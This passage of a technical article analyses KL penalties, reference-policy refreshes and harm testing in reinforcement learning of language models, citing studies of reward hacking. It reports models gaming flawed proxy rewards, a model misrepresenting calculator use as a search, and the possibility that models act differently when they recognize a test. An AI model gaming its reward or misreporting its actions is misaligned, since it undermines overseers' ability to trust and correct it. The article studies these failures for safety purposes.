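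A related forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, suggests capping the density ratio, as a quantilizer does, and says that true utility still improves under heavy-tailed error. In the power-law example, responses that score above a million have a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A cap of 1,000 on the density ratio would limit that probability to 10⁻¹⁵, whereas the policy with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats raised it to 10⁻⁴.

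## Which safety guarantees survive a moving reference

Density-ratio caps, KL budgets and penalties toward π0 all support the same short argument for safety:

- Premise 1: the reference policy rarely causes serious harm.
- Premise 2: the trained policy is not much likelier than the reference to do any given thing.
- Conclusion: the trained policy rarely causes serious harm.

If the density ratio of the trained policy to the reference is capped at M, and the reference causes harm with probability p0, then the trained policy causes that harm with probability at most M·p0. This is the quantilizer bound, and it holds for any kind of harm.

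With a fixed reference, premise 1 is about π0, which was trained on human text and example answers. The proxy reward played no part in that training, so π0 has no special tendency to exploit the proxy's errors.

A refresh keeps premise 2 true within each round, but premise 1 then describes a policy that optimization has already shaped. In the three-response example, five rounds at β = 1 multiply C's probability by 6.3, 5.2, 3.8, 2.6 and 1.8. The shrinking multipliers make premise 2 look safer every round, but the fifth round's reference already gives C 32 percent of the time.

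Developers could support premise 1 for the new reference with the previous round's conclusion, but then the factors multiply across rounds, as they do for a quantilizer with a moving base. Otherwise, developers need new evidence about the new reference.

### Monotonic improvement concerns the training reward

Trust-region methods have a guarantee that does survive a moving reference, but it is about the reward. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a performance measure that improves at every step, even when an algorithm can only estimate which actions are best. Their *conservative policy iteration* finds a policy π′ that usually picks better actions than the current policy π, then moves a fraction α of the way toward it:

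π_new = (1 − α)·π + α·π′.

Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of π′'s actions in the states that π visits. Let ε be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any one state, and let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Kakade and Langford proved that expected reward rises by at least

(α/(1 − γ))·[ 𝔸 − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α)) ].

The subtracted term accounts for the new policy visiting different states, where π′ may choose poor actions. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the step α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). This bound is never negative, but it can be small. With 𝔸 = 0.1 and R = 2, it is about 0.0006.

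Schulman and colleagues extended the result from mixtures to any stochastic policy by replacing α with the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. They call the expected reward the "true objective" to distinguish it from the estimate that the algorithm maximizes, but the proof takes the reward function as given.

When a whole response counts as one action, there are no later states, so γ = 0 and the subtracted term disappears. Every exact step in a better direction then raises the average reward. This happened in the ten rounds of the running example, but expected harm rose as well.

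A step can also be conservative about average reward yet make a rare event much more likely. The best π′ in the example always answers C, so one step with α = 0.1 raises the probability of C from 0.1 to 10.1 percent.

Even for the reward, practical algorithms have weaker guarantees. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) bounds how far performance can fall in one trust-region update but does not guarantee that it will rise. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that there is still no version of conservative policy iteration that keeps the guarantee at every step with function approximators such as neural networks.

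### Testing each new reference

Developers can test each new reference before they rely on it. If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the chance of finding no harm in n independent responses is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so for n above 30, the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this *rule of three* to surgeons who report operations without complications.

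After 10,000 clean samples, the reference's harm rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the next round can make a response ten times as likely, the resulting policy's rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, and after another untested round it could reach 3 in 100. To show that the rate stays below one in a million after a single such round, the developers would need 30 million clean samples from the reference.

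Testing the new policy itself would give the same assurance with 3 million clean samples. For harms that a test recognizes, testing the final policy therefore takes fewer samples than testing its reference, and the two-premise argument adds little. The argument is most valuable for harms that tests miss, but testing a new reference cannot establish premise 1 for those harms.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were as well as how many patients the researchers studied. If an evaluation detects only a tenth of harmful responses, 10,000 clean samples are still consistent with a harmful-response rate of 3 in 1,000. If it detects none, they are consistent with any rate. In the running example, nobody observes C's harm, so every round would pass, including those in which C is the most common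 response.

Repeated testing adds a smaller problem. If a team tests 20 references at 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can be as high as 64 percent. Doubling the number of samples in each test fixes this, because a limit of 6/n for each test holds for all 20 together with 95 percent confidence.

The samples must also be random draws from the policy. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

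Angell and colleagues then reduced the number of samples needed by using *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's harm rate. With 500 samples, the method can measure rates of about 1 in 10,000. But it needs a judge that recognizes the harm and an altered model that produces it. The estimates apply to particular prompts, and ordinary rewording of a prompt could change them by several orders of magnitude.

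Other methods also reach further into the tail, with conditions of their own:

- Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each prompt is to produce a given behavior, then extrapolated from the largest of these probabilities. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. They describe one fixed model, so a refresh would call for a new forecast.
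- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, searched for increasingly severe responses in stages and multiplied the probabilities of passing each stage. This took as few as 200 evaluations. It requires a score that rises gradually with severity, such as response length, and the team warns that the resulting probabilities depend on an artificial distribution of prompts and do not estimate rates in real use.

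Realistic prompts help more with common problems than with rare ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had an unreleased model write a new one. Coverage then depends on collecting enough samples and recognizing misbehavior in them. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior was about 3 in 100,000, which is also the upper bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean samples.

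For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of simulating deployment at about 1 in 200,000 messages. It also addresses the concern that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and nearly all traditional tests.

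Long use can provide better evidence than any of these tests. Premise 1 is much better supported for a reference that has answered a billion messages under close monitoring than for a checkpoint from 200 steps ago. Frequent refreshes leave no time to build such a record.

The stored π0 can also help people find harms that no automatic judge recognizes. Developers can rank the current policy's responses by their density ratio to π0 and read the highest-ranked ones. After three rounds in the example, C is 123 times as likely as it was under π0, while B is only 6 times as likely. Measured against the previous round's policy, the ratios are 3.8 and 1.4, so C stands out much less.

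### Correcting the proxy with new labels

Another reply is that fresh labels correct the proxy reward before the next round can exploit its errors. If the corrected reward penalizes a harmful response, optimization makes that response rarer. This helps wherever labelers can see the error. But some over-optimization remained even in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, where the labeler also defined true quality and so could see every error.

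An error can survive even if labelers notice it fairly often. In the running example, labelers who don't notice the harm prefer C to B 73 percent of the time. Suppose labelers notice the harm in a fraction f of comparisons and then always choose B. C still wins 0.73·(1 − f) of the comparisons, which is more than half unless f exceeds 32 percent. If labelers notice the harm in only a quarter of comparisons, a reward model fitted to their choices still ranks C above B, and repeated refreshes end at C.

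More labels would only give a more precise estimate of the same mistaken preference. Labelers would need better information, such as the results of running a piece of code, or time to check a claim. Developers also need to look for changes that labelers might not consider errors, such as the mystical tone that grew from cycle to cycle in Roe and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether the original checkpoint deserves trust

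Premise 1 may be false even for π0. A supervised model can give dangerous advice, and training on a reward that penalizes such advice can produce a safer policy. In Magnetic Preference Optimization, for example, the policy scored as safer on a separate cost model after each round. A team could reasonably test such a policy thoroughly and then freeze it as a better fixed reference. The new reference would keep the progress on recognized harms, but also any unrecognized harms that training had made more common.

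*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* raises a deeper problem, which applies even if the people whom π0 imitates are completely trustworthy. If τ is the trusted people's policy, β the imitator and π the trained policy, then imitation learning makes KL(τ ‖ β) small and the penalty makes KL(π ‖ β) small, but neither limits KL(π ‖ τ). For example, if the trusted people never take some action and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand, a policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the trusted people.

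A reward maximizer could use this gap, as the paper's theorem on ideal Bayesian imitators shows. Such an imitator weighs every computable explanation of human behavior, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit in the explanation's length. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any explanation of how people behave, and add an instruction to maximize the reward once some event E has happened.
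2. If E has never happened, the original and modified explanations fit the data equally well, so the data cannot reduce the weight of one relative to the other.
3. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the modified explanations together keep at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
4. A policy that starts maximizing the reward when E happens therefore adds at most Δ bits of divergence, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues.

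At 100 bits, the KL divergence would be 69 nats, and Anthropic's 2022 runs typically stayed below 100 nats. The bound doesn't depend on how safe the people are.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the team looked for a similar effect in Mixtral 8x7B. One copy of the model played a student, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. Each 256-token episode had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, measured from the model before reinforcement learning.

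With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model gave further silence a higher probability, so continuing used little more. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the untrained teacher better in 89 percent of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85 percent of those with the 10-nat policy. This supports the claim that a policy can switch, within a small budget, to simple behavior that people would rarely show. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing strategies are generally simple, which the theorem also assumes.

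These results weaken the case for trusting π0, but they don't support refreshing the reference. If the silent teacher became the new reference, its silence would add no KL divergence, and its next change could diverge by another 20 nats.

The paper's proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator that keeps every explanation that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the correct explanation is among them, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then within b nats of people, which restores the protection that ordinary imitation loses.

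One drawback is that the imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system has to ask a person for help. Nobody has found a practical way to build this imitator for language models. The paper also acknowledges that keeping a policy close to human behavior could limit superhuman performance. Refreshing the reference would cancel the guarantee, because the imitator would then imitate the optimized policy instead of people.

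### Correlation holds for one base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the assumption that the reference is safe with an assumption about the reward. They assume that the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving, but a policy trained to maximize it blocks highway on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway moves faster.

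Let G be the policy's gain in true reward over the base and G̃ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

G ≥ (1/r)·[ G̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ],

where χ² is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. If the right side is positive, true reward has improved. The theorem doesn't promise that any policy will achieve this. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

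Suppose the true rewards in the running example are 0 for A, 1 for B and −10 for C. (If C's true reward were −100, the correlation would be negative even under π0, and the theorem would not apply.) The table shows three rounds, with a refresh after each. The guaranteed gain is calculated from the bound, with π0 as the base in every round.

| Rounds | Correlation under the latest policy | Guaranteed gain in true reward over π0 | Actual gain over π0 |
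|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.053 | 0.077 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 3 | −0.61 | none | −0.71 |

With π0 as the base, the guarantee shrinks in the second round and disappears in the third, which would be a useful signal to stop. If the team instead makes π1 the base but keeps using the old correlation of 0.53, the bound implies that the second round will improve on the first, but true reward falls by 0.056. With the correct correlation of 0.16, the bound gives no guarantee of improvement. The team must therefore remeasure the correlation after a refresh. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this definition, also assumes a correlation under the reference policy.

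Like testing for harm, the measurement can miss C. Most samples of 100 responses from π0 contain no C, and in those samples the proxy and true rewards agree perfectly, so the recommended penalty is zero.

A χ² limit also protects against rare events better than a KL limit does. Under a χ² limit, the probability of an event can rise from p0 under the base to at most p0 + √(χ²·p0·(1 − p0)). For a one-in-a-million event, a χ² limit of 1 allows 0.1 percent, whereas a KL limit of 1 nat allows 9.5 percent. Refreshing the reference removes this advantage quickly. If every round uses the full χ² limit on the same event, its probability rises from one in a million to 0.1 percent after one round, 3.3 percent after two and 21 percent after three.

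In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best χ² penalty reached 16.94. This difference is smaller than the variation between seeds in the KL runs (0.27). Both penalties prevented reward hacking, but the experiment is weak evidence that χ² is better for chat models.

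For agents that take many actions, the choice of what to penalize mattered more. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalizing changes in individual actions did no better than the base policy. Small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in how often each combination of patient state and dose occurred improved true reward by about a third.

### What a fixed reference costs

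A fixed reference can also block useful learning. Wolf and colleagues describe restarting from the supervised model as robust but limiting, and Xie and colleagues' two-response example shows how slowly online DPO may discover a good response that π0 rarely gives. This drawback is clearest when a rule checks the answers. In Ackermann and colleagues' grade-school mathematics test, there were few reward errors to exploit, and the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points.

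When the proxy reward is flawed, the drawback of a fixed reference is harder to separate from its benefit. In the running example at β = 1, the fixed reference limits the good response B to 23 percent. A weaker penalty could raise B to at most 62 percent, at which point C has 19 percent. Refreshing the reference moves the policy along the same path as weakening the penalty, so it cannot increase B without also increasing C. To do better, the developers would have to correct the reward, which would also make a weaker penalty safe.

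The table lists each design's guarantees and the conditions they depend on. M is the limit on the density ratio in one round, and R is the range of rewards.

| Design | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed π0, capped density ratio | Expected harm at most M times π0's | π0 rarely causes harm; the trained network respects the cap |
| Fixed π0, KL budget D | An event's probability stays below about (D + log 2)/log(1/p0) | p0 is extremely small; the budget covers all training since π0 |
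| Fixed π0, χ² penalty | A lower limit on the gain in true reward | The team knows the correlation under π0, including on rare responses |
| Fixed cautious imitator, KL budget | The same KL budget measured from trusted people | The imitator considers the correct explanation; people can help; nobody has built one for language models |
| Moving proximal center with a share a of the penalty on π0 | Density ratio to π0 at most exp(R/(aβ)) | aβ, π0 and the reward scale stay fixed; steps are exact |
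| k refreshes, capped density ratio in each round | Expected harm at most M^k times π0's | k includes refreshes in earlier training runs |
| Refreshes with a test of every new policy | Rate of recognized harm below about 3/n for the tested policy | Independent samples from realistic prompts; no harm found |
| Refreshes with new labels | No fixed limit; the proxy improves where labelers see its errors | Labelers notice an error often enough to reverse their preference |
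| Trust-region steps alone | Training reward does not fall | Accurate advantage estimates and small enough steps |
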